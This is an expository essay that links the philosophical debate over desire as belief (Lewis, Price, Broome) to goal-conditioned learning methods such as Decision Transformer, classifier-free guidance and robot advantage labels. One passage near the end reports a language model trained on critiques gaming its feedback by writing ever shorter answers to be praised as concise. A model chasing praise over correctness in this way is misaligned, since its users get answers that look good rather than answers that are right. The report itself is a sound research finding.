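The voter's numbers fit the equation if we reinterpret them. The 0.9 for a harmless Meane becomes the probability that things are good if the department hires a harmless Meane, and the 0.3 becomes the corresponding probability for a quarrelsome one. The value of hiring Meane is still 0.72 before the referee's letter and 0.54 after it.

Lewis's results about conditionals do not undermine any of this, because the thesis doesn't need a fixed proposition whose credence always equals P(G | A). Nissan-Rozen attributes this diagnosis to Broome and finds it hard to accept, because it seems to make the possibility of anti-Humeanism depend on the meaning of "if". If "If A, then things are good" were a proposition with the right probability, it could serve as Å, and V(A) = P(G | A) would imply the equation that Lewis refuted. However, Lewis's proofs rule out such a proposition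 in all but trivial cases, so the consistency of V(A) = P(G | A) does not depend on what "if" means.

### Why Lewis was not satisfied

Lewis did not try to refute desire by necessity. According to Campbell, he called it "comparatively simple and unproblematic", but also said that Price's proposal was "not the right form of anti-Humeanism". He explained this so briefly that readers have had to guess his reasons.

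Campbell's explanation starts from two Humean claims: beliefs do not fix what a rational person desires, and two rational people with the same initial opinions and the same evidence can still want different things. Desire by necessity contradicts both. Campbell suggests that Lewis was looking for a more modest opponent, who ties each person's desires to their beliefs but allows rational people to differ in their ultimate aims. Lewis presumably thought the stronger position had no real chance of being true. Nissan-Rozen finds Lewis's reasons unclear. To him, Lewis seems to reject the thesis as a false description of people, which would be an odd objection to a claim about what rationality requires.

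A better objection may be that beliefs have too small a role in the equation. Suppose G is an ordinary fact, such as that nobody suffers. The voter's beliefs then affect V(A) only through how likely the voter thinks it is that nobody suffers if the department hires Meane. A Humean would say this voter has one basic desire and some ordinary beliefs about how to satisfy it. The desire is unusual because every rational person has it, but no belief produces it, and the anti-Humean wanted beliefs about what is good to produce desires.

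The anti-Humean can get closer to this by letting G depend on what is good as well as on the ordinary facts. Suppose the voter knows that Meane is the better philosopher and Neiss the better colleague, but is only 60 per cent confident that philosophical ability is what matters. If things are good if and only if the department chooses whoever is better in the respect that matters, hiring Meane has a value of 0.6. An argument that raises the voter's confidence to 70 per cent raises this value to 0.7, although the voter has learned nothing new about Meane. The voter's desire has changed because of a change of mind about what is good. A Humean can still say that the voter must have wanted things to be good all along.

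### Two friends in the water

Each of these theses divides possibilities into those that are good and those that are not. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* uses an example to argue that this is too crude. Ann and Bob fall off a boat and are about to drown. Their friends on board care about them equally and are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and just as certain that saving Bob would be. But they find saving both about twice as desirable as saving one. If their credence that saving Ann would be good is 0.99, Lewis's equation gives saving her a value of 0.99. Saving both should then have a value of about 1.98, but a credence cannot exceed 1.

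"Twice as desirable" has a definite meaning here because Lewis's equation fixes the scale. Suppose both friends drowning is certainly bad. If the friends on board are indifferent between saving Ann for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither, then saving both is twice as desirable as saving Ann.

Someone defending the equation could lower the credences. For saving both friends to have twice the value of saving Ann, the credence that saving Ann would be good could be at most 1/2, the chance that a fair coin lands heads. If six friends had fallen in, the credence for each could be at most 1/6. Alternatively, the defender could deny that the second rescue adds much value. If the credence is 0.9 that saving Ann would be good and 0.95 that saving both would be, saving Bob as well increases the value by little more than 5 per cent. But people who had just pulled Ann out of the water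 would still risk a great deal to save Bob.

Special circumstances could change how much the second rescue matters. Choosing between Ann and Bob might cause guilt, or Ann and Bob might hate each other so much that each would be happier if the other were dead. Bradley and Stefánsson doubt that rationality could require people to give such considerations enough weight for the equation to hold. They add that the example counts equally against the causal version, since the result of saving both friends is also about twice as good as that of saving one.

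The same example is a problem for Price, because learning that Ann is safe would give nobody a reason to doubt that this is good. A defender of desire by necessity could say that if only one friend survives, there is a 50 per cent chance that things are good. This gives the right numbers, but the people on the boat may know exactly what has happened and be sure that it is better than losing both friends and worse than losing neither.

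### Degrees of goodness

Broome's thesis, *desire as expectation*, allows for any number of degrees of goodness. Let Gᵢ be the proposition that the world is good to degree i. The value of A is then the average of these degrees, weighted by their probabilities given A:

V(A) = Σ i·P(Gᵢ | A)

Suppose that the world is good to degree 0 if Ann and Bob both drown, 1 if one survives and 2 if both do. If Bob has a 10 per cent chance of surviving whatever happens to Ann, her survival has a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, and the survival of both has a value of 2. Everyone on board can value these outcomes differently while being certain that each rescue would be good. The degrees measure how good things are, so they do not have to lie between 0 and 1, and someone who is certain that a cup of tea and a cure for malaria would both be good can still want the cure more.

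Broome's formula follows from Jeffrey's averaging rule. Every world in A ∧ Gᵢ has value i, so V(A ∧ Gᵢ) = i, and averaging over the degrees gives the formula. The consistency proof therefore still works. As long as each world keeps its degree, the formula holds for every credence function and after every update. If the only degrees are 1 and 0, the formula reduces to V(A) = P(G | A).

This explains why Broome could recommend the thesis to both sides. In his view, the two sides disagree about what makes a world good. Humeans think people's desires ultimately determine this, and anti-Humeans deny it. Nissan-Rozen goes further and argues that the thesis is irrelevant to the dispute, because one can state it without mentioning beliefs, as V(A ∧ Gᵢ) = i. He says much the same about Price's thesis. He is right if the same world can have different degrees of goodness for different agents. But if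 the degrees are the same for everyone, the formula implies that all rational agents value fully described worlds alike, which no Humean would accept.

It might seem better to avoid degrees of goodness, since people are often surer that one thing is better than another than they are of how good either is. Nissan-Rozen develops a theory that uses only credences about which of two acts is morally better. The agent prefers an act if it is more likely than not to be the better one, and a further rule determines how confident the agent should be about gambles, given their confidence about the outcomes. Suppose that X is probably better than Y, and Y is probably better than Z. To avoid preferences that go round in a circle, the agent's credences must satisfy

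P(X is better than Z) = P(X is better than Y) + P(Y is better than Z) − 1/2

Someone who is certain that X is better than Z can therefore be 75 per cent confident of each of the other two comparisons. But adding an outcome worse than Z forces some of these credences down, and they keep falling as the list of outcomes grows. For example, if accidents can kill between 0 and 10 people and each extra death matters equally, repeated use of the formula shows that the agent can be at most 55 per cent confident that any particular extra death makes things worse. With a long enough list, the agent is close to indifferent between neighbouring outcomes. Broome's thesis avoids this problem because someone can be certain that one degree of goodness is higher than another even if the difference is small.

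### Changing the degrees

Bradley and Stefánsson accept desire as expectation but revise it to fit Jeffrey's scale. On that scale, learning A changes V(A) to the value of a tautology. But the other side of Broome's equation does not change if the contents of the Gᵢ are fixed, because learning A leaves credences conditional on A unchanged.

In the earlier example of surviving the day, the value of surviving dropped from 1 to 0 once you were certain of it. But if G₁ still contains the worlds in which you survive, Broome's equation continues to give a value of 1.

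Their solution is to let worlds move from one degree to another. They replace Gᵢ with Gᵢ(V), the set of worlds to which the agent's present value function assigns i:

V(A) = Σ i·P(Gᵢ(V) | A)

The worlds in which you survive belong to G₁(V) before the news and to G₀(V) afterwards, so the equation correctly gives 1 and then 0.

Bradley and Stefánsson think this also allows a thesis closer to Lewis's original one, namely that V(A) = Σ i·P(Åᵢ), where Åᵢ is the proposition that A would be good to degree i. One possible explanation is that P(Åᵢ) always equals P(Gᵢ | A). Broome rejected this explanation because Lewis's results about conditionals rule out any fixed proposition with that probability. If the contents of Åᵢ and Gᵢ can change, these results no longer apply.

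The revision is consistent, but it makes a shift in the zero point of the scale look like a change of mind about what is good. You do not think any less of surviving once you know that you have survived. Bradley and Stefánsson say that an anti-Humean can accept such changes because changes in belief cause them. That is true here, but the belief that changes is about whether you survived, not about value.

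They also give the example of someone who expects a Liberal Democrat government to be very bad, hears the party's leader explain its policies and becomes less pessimistic. On the fixed scale, this person now thinks the party is more likely to govern in one of the better ways, but each world's degree of goodness is unchanged. Broome's original thesis can describe both examples on that scale without revision.

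### A later triviality result

Nissan-Rozen returned to the subject in *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* (2015), which treats desire by necessity and desire as expectation as the same thesis. The paper shows that this thesis and three other conditions that Nissan-Rozen considers reasonable can all hold together only in trivial cases.

The thesis is still consistent. For any choice of G, it is compatible with averaging and conditionalization, and it allows uncertainty and a wide range of preferences. So at least one of the three conditions must require more than those two rules do, and an anti-Humean can keep the thesis by rejecting the extra requirement.

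It is easy to add a plausible requirement that would lead to a contradiction. For instance, one might require every A to have a fixed halo Å that agrees with G wherever A is true, and the agent's credence in Å to be independent of A. P(Å) would then equal P(Å | A), and therefore P(G | A), and Lewis's original contradiction would return. The obvious response would be to drop the independence requirement, since learning what the department did can be evidence about whether it was a good idea.

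### Utility as the chance of meeting a target

The consistency of V(A) = P(G | A) is less of a victory for the anti-Humean than it seems, because one can describe almost anyone's values in this way. Take any agent whose values fit on a scale from 0 to 1, and let v(w) be the value of world w. Now imagine a wheel that stops at a random number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely and no connection to anything the agent cares about. Let G be the proposition that this number is no higher than the value of the world. In a world with a value of 0.9, G has a probability of 0.9, and in general P(G | w) = v(w). It follows that

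P(G | A) = Σ P(w | A)·P(G | w) = Σ P(w | A)·v(w) = V(A)

The value of A is now the probability of a single event that either happens or does not.

Castagnoli and LiCalzi, and later Bordley and LiCalzi, proposed understanding utility in this way, as the probability of meeting an uncertain target. Suppose someone gives $0 a utility of 0, $50 a utility of 0.8 and $100 a utility of 1. They will prefer a certain $50 to a coin toss for $100, because 0.8 is more than 0.5. Someone who cared only about reaching a target would make the same choice if they were 80 per cent confident that the target was above $0 and no higher than $50, and otherwise expected it to be between $50 and $100. The certain $50 would have an 80 per cent chance of meeting the target, and the coin toss a 50 per cent chance. (A goal-conditioned predictor's success label can also play the part of G.)

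With the wheel, even two grades are enough to describe the friends on the boat. If one survivor is worth half as much as two, G has a probability of 1/2 when only one survives. The example of Ann and Bob is therefore an objection to treating that 1/2 as the friends' credence that things are good, not to using the formula to represent values.

Ordinary evidence does not disturb the representation, because learning about Meane's temper, for example, changes how likely the various worlds are but not the probability of G in each of them. Evidence about the wheel would disturb it. If the voter conditionalized on G, P(G | A) would become 1 for every A that was still possible, and the voter would have no preferences left. But finding out where a wheel stopped should not change how much anyone wants to hire Meane. The wheel is only a device for representing the voter's values, and the voter need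 not have any beliefs about it.

### Whose standard of goodness

The voter who enjoys quarrels has the values 0.9 and 0.3 swapped, so before the referee's letter this voter gives hiring Meane a value of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.48, compared with 0.72 for the original voter. Both voters can use the same wheel. If the department hires a harmless Meane, the original voter's G is true when the wheel stops at 0.9 or below, and the other voter's G is true when it stops at 0.3 or below. Both voters satisfy V(A) = P(G | A), each with a different G. Neither has made a mistake, and a Humean can accept all of this.

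Campbell uses the order of the quantifiers to separate two claims that this one equation can express:

- For every rational agent, there is a proposition G such that, for every A, V(A) = P(G | A).
- There is a proposition G such that, for every rational agent and every A, V(A) = P(G | A).

Rational people with the same credences can want different things if G may vary from agent to agent, but not if one G applies to all rational agents. In the second case, either the two voters differ in some credence about G or at least one of them is irrational. The same applies to Broome's degrees of goodness. The dispute between Humeans and anti-Humeans is therefore about whether all rational agents share one standard, which the equation does not settle.

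People's preferences don't settle the question either. An anti-Humean could say that the two voters share a single G and disagree about when it is true. The original voter would have a credence of 0.9 that things are good given that the department hires a harmless Meane, and the quarrel-lover would have a credence of 0.3. This fits their choices just as well as saying that they have different tastes. To show that these credences are more than a new label for tastes, the anti-Humean would have to explain what G means and what could count as evidence for it. There would be some reason to call the quarrel-lover's 0.3 a belief about what is good if a good argument about how departments ought to work could rationally require the quarrel-lover to change it. If no argument or evidence could do so, the Humean could reasonably go on calling it a taste.

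## How goal-conditioned predictors are trained and used

According to desire by necessity, the value of an action is the probability of G given that action. A goal-conditioned predictor estimates the reverse, the probability of the action given G. Bayes' theorem relates the two, so a model that has only learned to predict actions can still favour the ones that make success more likely.

The training records can come from people or earlier versions of the model. Engineers label each recorded action with an outcome it led to, such as "success" or "failure", and after training they give the model the label for the outcome they want.

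The model is trained by ordinary imitation, with the label as an extra input. Each example makes the recorded action more probable in that situation under that label. Failures are useful examples too. A recording of a robot dropping a cup makes dropping more probable under the label "failure", which nobody has to enter when using the trained model.

### Habit and success

Suppose a robot has tried 1,000 times to put a cup on a shelf (the numbers are invented). It held the cup by the rim in 500 attempts, of which 100 succeeded, by the body in 300, of which 150 succeeded, and by the handle in 200, of which 180 succeeded. In total, 430 attempts succeeded. A model that has learned these frequencies and receives the label "success" will therefore choose the rim with probability 100/430, or about 0.23, the body with probability about 0.35 and the handle with probability about 0.42.

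To get the general formula, write s for the situation and a for the action. One can calculate the probability that the robot takes action a and succeeds in two ways, which must agree:

P(a | s)·P(G | s, a) = P(G | s)·P(a | s, G)

P(G | s) is the same for every action, so dividing by it gives

P(a | s, G) ∝ P(a | s)·P(G | s, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is how often the robot took the action in the records, and the second is how often the action succeeded. For the three grips, the products are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. They add up to 0.43, and dividing each by 0.43 gives the same probabilities as before.

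Under desire by necessity, the second factor is the value of the action. The first factor makes the model favour actions that were common in the records, so it does not simply pick the action with the highest value. If the robot had held the cup by the rim in 60 per cent of its attempts, by the body in 39 per cent and by the handle in 1 per cent, the model would choose the handle about 3 per cent of the time, although it is by far the best grip.

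Conditioning on success still raises the robot's chance of success, from 0.43 to 0.60 with the original numbers. For a single decision, the new chance is the average of P(G | s, a)² over the recorded actions, divided by the average of P(G | s, a). An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the chance of success cannot fall, as long as the success rates in the records reflect what the actions do and not some hidden cause.

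Conditioning on success also maximizes a score. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines the score of a way of choosing actions as the average logarithm of P(G | s, a) minus a penalty for departing from the recorded habits. The penalty is the average logarithm of the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one. In the cup example, conditioning on success scores −0.84, compared with −1.03 for carrying on as before and −1.71 for always using the handle. Always using the handle would succeed most often, but the penalty for departing so far from habit outweighs that gain.

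### Returns, goals and tags

The method dates to at least 2019, when Jürgen Schmidhuber published *Reinforcement learning upside down*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system often learns to predict how much reward an action will bring. Schmidhuber proposed making the reward an input and the action the output. *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, published the same year by Aviral Kumar, Xue Bin Peng and Sergey Levine, used either the *return* (the total reward still to come) or the action's *advantage* (how much better the action was than the average in its situation) as the input. Decision Transformer followed in 2021 and treated a whole record of situations, actions and returns as a sequence, much as a language model treats text. Developers of language models have also put tags meaning "good" or "bad" in front of training texts and then started new texts with the "good" tag.

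If the label is a return, success means reaching the total reward that the user asked for. In *goal-conditioned behavioural cloning*, the label is a situation that the recorded agent reached later, and success means reaching that situation. Labelling takes very little work, because every recording shows the agent reaching some situation. If a robot tries to put a cup on a shelf but the cup lands in the sink, the recording becomes an example of how to put a cup in the sink.

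### Sharpening the choice

Engineers who want the model to depend less on habit can raise the success term to a power w:

P_w(a | s, G) ∝ P(a | s)·P(G | s, a)^w

Squaring the success rates of the three grips gives 0.04, 0.25 and 0.81. Multiplying these by the original frequencies and rescaling gives the handle a probability of 0.63, up from 0.42 with the unsquared rates. Higher powers favour the handle even more.

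| Power of the success term | Rim | Body | Handle | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (imitates the records) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 1 (conditions on success) | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Engineers do not need a separate model to estimate how likely each action is to succeed. The formula for conditioning on success implies that this probability, P(G | s, a), is proportional to P(a | s, G)/P(a | s), a ratio of two predictions about actions. A single model can make both predictions if engineers sometimes leave the label blank during training. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) leave it blank a tenth of the time in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*.

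They use this ratio in *diffusion* models and the closely related *flow-matching* models, which turn random noise into an image, or in this case a movement, over a series of small steps. At each step, their network calculates one direction with the label blank and another with the label "good". The system then moves in the direction

blank + w·(good − blank)

When w is 0, the system imitates the records, and when w is 1, it conditions on the label in the usual way. Larger values move the prediction past the "good" one and further from the blank one. Developers of image generators call this *classifier-free guidance*. Ideally, it has the same effect as raising the success term to the power w. Engineers can try several values of w without retraining the model.

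Frans and colleagues tested guidance on 24 simulated tasks in which success meant reaching a goal state, with w fixed at 3. In a giant maze, the success rate rose from 4 per cent with ordinary conditioning to 30 per cent. In a task where a simulated arm moved a cube using camera images, it rose from 13 to 37 per cent. But in a maze with teleporters it dropped from 46 to 41 per cent, and on the hardest puzzle every method scored 0. None of these systems learned a value function, so the improvements came entirely from comparing two predictions of what the recorded agent would do.

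In other experiments, Frans and colleagues labelled an action "good" if a value function estimated that it was at least as good as the average in its situation. In the cup example, the average chance of success is 0.43, so the body and the handle both count as good and the rim does not. Conditioning on this label rules out the rim and keeps the other two in their original proportions, so the body has a probability of 0.6 and the handle 0.4. The chance of success is then 0.66, higher than when the label is "success", but the robot is now more likely to choose the body, the worse of the two good grips, because the label does not record how good each one is.

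In theory, guidance should make no difference here, since 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power. Frans and colleagues acknowledge this but found that changing w could still improve performance. This may be because their networks only approximate the ideal predictions.

### Robots that follow a "good" label

Amin and colleagues, at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, also label actions by how they compare with what is typical. Their value network uses camera images to estimate how many more steps the robot will need to finish the task, with a large penalty for failure. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the estimate is 100 more steps at first, and 30 more after the robot has taken 50 steps. The robot is now on course to finish in 80 steps instead of 100, so its recent actions have an advantage of 20. If the advantage is above a threshold set for the task,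 the training example includes the words "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". When the robot works on its own, its instructions always include "Advantage: positive".

People also supply some of the labels by judging whether each attempt succeeded, and they can take over the controls to correct a mistake. Amin and colleagues label every correction as positive because they assume the experts' corrections are always good. After each round of attempts, they retrain the value network, relabel the data and retrain the robot's model.

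They mostly rely on the threshold rather than on guidance, because strong guidance can push a robot towards extreme, aggressive movements. Raising the threshold also makes the choice more selective. In the cup example, if only grips that succeed more than 60 per cent of the time counted as good, the model would always use the handle.

Learning from its own attempts and from corrections more than doubled how much the robot got done per hour, both when making espresso and when working on a varied pile of laundry, and roughly halved its failure rate on both tasks. In another experiment, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the previous model often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. This result is better evidence for the labels themselves than the first, because nobody corrected the robot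 or gave it new demonstrations. On a simpler laundry task, Amin and colleagues used the same data to train models with two standard reinforcement-learning methods, and both models folded far fewer items per hour.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later robot model from the same company that relies more directly on human judgement. Its training data include failures and attempts by earlier models. People rate the quality of each attempt from 1 to 5 and mark the parts that contain a mistake, and another label gives its length. When using the model, engineers always ask for a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a length shorter than about 85 per cent of the recorded attempts. This combination can be rare in the recorded attempts, so the engineers rely on the model to generalize.

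Ai and colleagues sometimes add guidance on these labels, with a weight of 1.3, 1.7 or 2.2. They apply the weight to a prediction that already includes the labels, so their printed formula raises the success term to a power between 2.3 and 3.2. Their single general model performed about as well as the separate models Amin and colleagues had trained earlier for each task, and was faster at building boxes and folding varied laundry. A version trained without the quality, mistake and length labels did worse on all of these tasks, especially in successes per hour, as one would expect if it imitated a mixture of good and bad attempts.

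Other robotics researchers have used similar labels. *Value as Memory* (2026) combines a yes-or-no label for high advantage with guidance. *PrefPI* (2026) bases the label on judgements about which robot behaviours are preferable, and uses guidance to steer the model as it generates each action. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, starts from the prediction under the bad label instead of the blank one and moves towards the prediction under the good label. With "failure" and "success" as the labels in the cup example, a weight of 2 would give the handle a probability of about 0.90, compared with 0.63 when starting from the blank label. The probability is higher because the formula now also divides by each grip's chance of failure, which is only 0.1 for the handle.

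### Making the label matter

A model can learn to imitate well while making little use of the label. In *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, Zhou and Levine (2026) studied models that take a numerical advantage as their label, using 20 simulated tasks. Replacing the true labels with random ones barely altered the direction in which each training step changed the network. Switching from a low label to a high one also changed the model's actions less than half as much as changing the initial random noise. The system formally predicted P(a | s, G), but its predictions were close to P(a | s) in practice.

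Zhou and Levine suggest that this happens because the records usually contain only one action for any given situation. The model can then predict the action from the situation alone, and it learns little about how a different label should change the action. In the cup example, the model could learn what "success" means because the robot had tried all three grips in the same situation. If each starting position had appeared only once, with one grip, the model could have memorized the grip for each position without using the label.

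To fix this, they add actions that nobody recorded to the training data. For each situation, an imitation model proposes several alternatives, a value network scores them, and the main model trains on these labelled alternatives along with the real action. A separate part of the main model learns only how the label should change the ordinary imitation. Both changes make the actions more responsive to the label and improve performance. But the scores for the added actions are only the value network's estimates, so the main model depends more on their accuracy.

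Another drawback of numerical labels is that the model tries to match the requested number even when a better action is available. If the label is an advantage and the user asks for 0.07, the model should choose the body grip, whose advantage is 0.50 − 0.43 = 0.07, over the handle, whose advantage is 0.47. Ordinary guidance would only make it match the requested number more closely. Asking for a very high number is also risky, because the training data may contain no examples with similar labels.

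Zhou and Levine therefore run the model with both a high label and a low one, and push the action in the direction of the difference. They assume that an action's label is its true advantage plus random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. Dividing the probability of the high label by the probability of the low one then leaves a factor that grows exponentially with the advantage:

P(a | s)·exp(k·advantage)

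Here k is a positive number that depends on the two labels and the strength of guidance. A higher advantage now always makes an action more probable relative to its frequency in the records, so the user no longer has to guess which number to ask for.

Zhou and Levine's method did better overall on 26 simulated tasks than several others that used the same value estimates. A simpler alternative is to sample many actions from an imitation model and keep the one with the highest estimated value. With enough samples, this alternative did slightly better on the 20 tasks whose data came from scripted behaviour with random goals, though it took much more computation. Zhou and Levine's method still did much better on the other six tasks, whose data came from near-expert demonstrations.

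### Asking a language model for praise

Luo and colleagues use written feedback as the label, so success means getting a favourable critique. They have a language model with 7 billion parameters answer mathematics questions, and a second model, GPT-5-nano, write a short critique of each answer. They then train the first model to predict each answer from the question and the critique. When they use the trained model, they put a favourable critique before a new question, for example one that describes the answer as correct, clear and concise. The Bayes formula applies with this critique as G, so an answer becomes more probable if that kind of answer tends to get such praise.

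The critique placed before a question strongly affected the model's answers. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the model was right 68.5 per cent of the time with a favourable critique, but only 17.1 per cent of the time with one that described the answer as incoherent. The original model scored 63.8 per cent. The model included code in 74.3 per cent of its answers when the critique mentioned superfluous code, compared with 22.7 per cent when the critique was favourable. A standard version of the same language model, without this training, scored between 76 and 78 per cent whichever critique it was given.

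The way Luo and colleagues selected their training data may help explain why the label worked so much better here than in Zhou and Levine's first experiments. For each question, they chose one correct and one incorrect answer, so the model saw different answers to the same question under different critiques. This selection also qualifies their claim that the method needs no verifier, numerical scores or data filtering, because they used correctness to choose the answers and GPT-5-nano's numerical scores to decide which critiques were favourable. The training itself, however, used only the critiques.

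Training on the recorded answers raised the average score on five mathematics tests only from 27.0 to 28.8 per cent. Luo and colleagues then repeated the cycle. They asked the model for answers that would get a favourable critique, had GPT-5-nano critique the answers it gave, and trained the model on those answers with their new critiques. If the model was asked for a correct answer and gave a confused one, it learned to associate that answer with criticism instead of praise. This raised the average to 38.7 per cent, compared with 38.4 for GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that used GPT-5-nano's numerical scores. Conditioning on praise did at least as well as maximizing a score, though the difference is too small to show that one method is better.

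A model can learn to earn praise in unhelpful ways, since an answer can be praised for things other than being correct. When Luo and colleagues requested critiques that included praise for being concise, the model was praised for short answers and wrote even shorter ones, until training became unstable. They had to remove comments about length from the critiques they asked for. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that use language as feedback, warns that a model trained this way may also learn to follow critiques even when they are wrong.

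## When success is evidence of luck or hidden causes

In the cup example, conditioning on success helped because each grip's past success rate was a good guide to its future success. Records can mislead when an action succeeded by luck, or when the people in them acted on information that the model lacks. A model that predicts a whole course of events can also wrongly predict that the environment will respond favourably.

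### Asking for a lucky result

Suppose a gamble pays 100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, while a safe action always pays 90. The records contain equal numbers of each. If the user asks for a return of 100, the model always gambles, because every return of 100 in the records came from the gamble. It then earns 10 on average instead of 90. More data would not help, since the model already predicts correctly which action led to a return of 100. If the gamble paid out only one time in a thousand, the model would still always choose it.

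Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) give this example, on a different scale, in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* They point out that asking for 90 would solve the problem. They also prove that asking for a high return works well if the environment is nearly deterministic and the requested return is common enough in the records. In their bound, the possible shortfall grows with the amount of randomness divided by the frequency of the requested return, so even slight randomness can cause a large shortfall when the requested return is rare.

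A model can do badly even when asked for the right return. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) describe a gambling task in which one action always pays 1, and another pays 1 half the time but has an average return of −2.5. When asked for a return of 1, the model chooses the losing action a third of the time, and its average return is −0.17.

Both examples go wrong because of the label. Someone who needs exactly 100 to pay off a debt should take the gamble, but "a return of 100" is a bad definition of success for someone who wants the highest average return. Russo describes a label that suits this second person. Each recorded attempt counts as a success with a probability proportional to its return, so an attempt that earned 90 has a 90 per cent chance of counting. The random wheel that represented graded goodness works in the same way. The table compares four labels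 for the original gamble.

| Label the user asks for | Success rate of gamble | Success rate of safe action | How often the model plays safe | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return of 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 10 |
| Return of 90 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 90 |
| Return of at least 90 | 0.1 | 1 | 91% | 83 |
| Random label based on the return | 0.1 | 0.9 | 90% | 82 |

Russo's guarantee that conditioning never lowers the average return applies to the random label. A threshold can do better, but it is riskier. In his example, 99 actions have volatile returns that average 0.5, and one has steady returns that average 0.9. The steady action beats a threshold of 0.8 about 92 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for a typical volatile one, so this threshold picks it out well. But at 0.99, a typical volatile action passes about 6 per cent of the time and the steady one less than 2 per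 cent. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users of the Decision Transformer generally ask for returns above the theoretical maximum, although a request that is too high or too low usually makes the model perform worse.

### When repetition helps

Even with a suitable label, success is weak evidence about the action if luck mostly determines the outcome. Russo considers two equally common actions that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time. Conditioning on success raises the overall success rate from 50 per cent to only 50.005 per cent.

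One can repeat the procedure by collecting new records from the improved model and conditioning on success again. Russo left open whether this eventually leads to the best choice. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that it does under fairly mild conditions, as long as the original records include the best actions. But it can take many rounds. With Russo's two actions, the model needs 230 before it chooses the better one 99 per cent of the time.

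Repetition can also make a model worse if it has to pursue several goals. In *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) study an environment with two possible end states and two actions. In one version, each action leads to its own state 60 per cent of the time and to the other 40 per cent. The user asks for each state equally often. Always choosing the action that matches the requested state gives the best possible success rate, 60 per cent.

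Suppose we retrain this model on its own attempts, labelling each one with the state it reached. Of the attempts that reached the first state, 40 per cent used the wrong action and got there by accident. The retrained model therefore chooses the wrong action 40 per cent of the time, and its success rate drops to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Further retraining does not restore the success rate. Relabelling a failed attempt to put a cup on a shelf as a lesson on putting it in the sink has the same drawback, because the cup may have ended up in the sink only because it slipped.

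This does not contradict Brun and Sun's theorem, because in their procedure each round builds on what the model did when pursuing a single goal. Here the records mix attempts at both goals, so every round starts again from an even split between the two actions.

The damage is small if accidents are rare. If actions are 99 per cent reliable, retraining would lower the success rate by only about one percentage point. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that these methods come close to the best behaviour in environments close enough to deterministic, though some of the results about endless retraining need extra conditions. The paper also gives an example in which a tiny change to a random environment makes the model's performance jump.

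### Taking luck out of the label

Paster and colleagues prove that a model can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if knowing the outcome does not help predict how the environment responded to the actions. A return of 100 doesn't meet this condition, because you can infer from it that the gamble paid out.

Their method, ESPER, sorts the recorded attempts into groups. It trains one network to choose the groups and a second to predict the environment's next response, and it adjusts the groups until knowing an attempt's group no longer helps the second network's predictions. It then labels each attempt with its group's average return. Ideally, every gamble would be labeled 10 and every safe action 90, whatever the individual attempt earned, and a user could safely ask for the highest label.

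Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with ordinary return-conditioning on three tasks, scaled so that the best possible average score was 1. ESPER scored 1.0 on the gambling task, 0.99 at Connect Four against an opponent that played partly at random, and 0.81 at the puzzle game 2048. Ordinary conditioning scored −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57.

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that ESPER does not allow for randomness in the rewards. ESPER can also give two very different ways of acting the same label because they have the same average return, and a model that follows this label may mix them up. *Dichotomy of Control* instead learns a label that describes the future actions but contains no information about luck in the rewards or the environment's responses. A separate network estimates the average return for each label, and the system selects the label with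 the highest estimate. ESPER and *Dichotomy of Control* both bring back estimates of average return, which the Decision Transformer was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What the demonstrators knew

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a different problem. One box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. In these records, every opened box contains a prize. A model trained on them will open a box at random and predict a prize with certainty, but it will find one only half the time.

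Ortega and colleagues write do(*a*) for an action that the model itself takes without having the expert's information. In this example, P(prize | box 1) is 1, but P(prize | do(box 1)) is 1/2.

The model in this example is overconfident, but it could not have chosen better. In other cases, a hidden cause leads to a worse choice. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a driver can take a mountain road or a valley road to work. The mountain road gets the driver there on time 95 per cent of the time when it is clear and 10 per cent when it is icy. The valley road does so 70 per cent of the time in any weather. The mountain road is icy on half of all mornings, but the driver checks the forecast and takes the mountain road only when it is clear.

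The records show success rates of 95 per cent for the mountain road and 70 per cent for the valley road. A model without the forecast would arrive on time by the mountain road only 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 52.5 per cent of the time. Conditioning on success makes the model take this road more often, so its overall success rate falls from 61 to 60 per cent. Raising the success term to the third power, as strong guidance does, lowers the rate to 57.5 per cent.

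The two probabilities differ in how they weight the hidden cause. If *k* stands for the state of the road, then

P(G | a) = Σ P(k | a)·P(G | a, k)

P(G | do(a)) = Σ P(k)·P(G | a, k)

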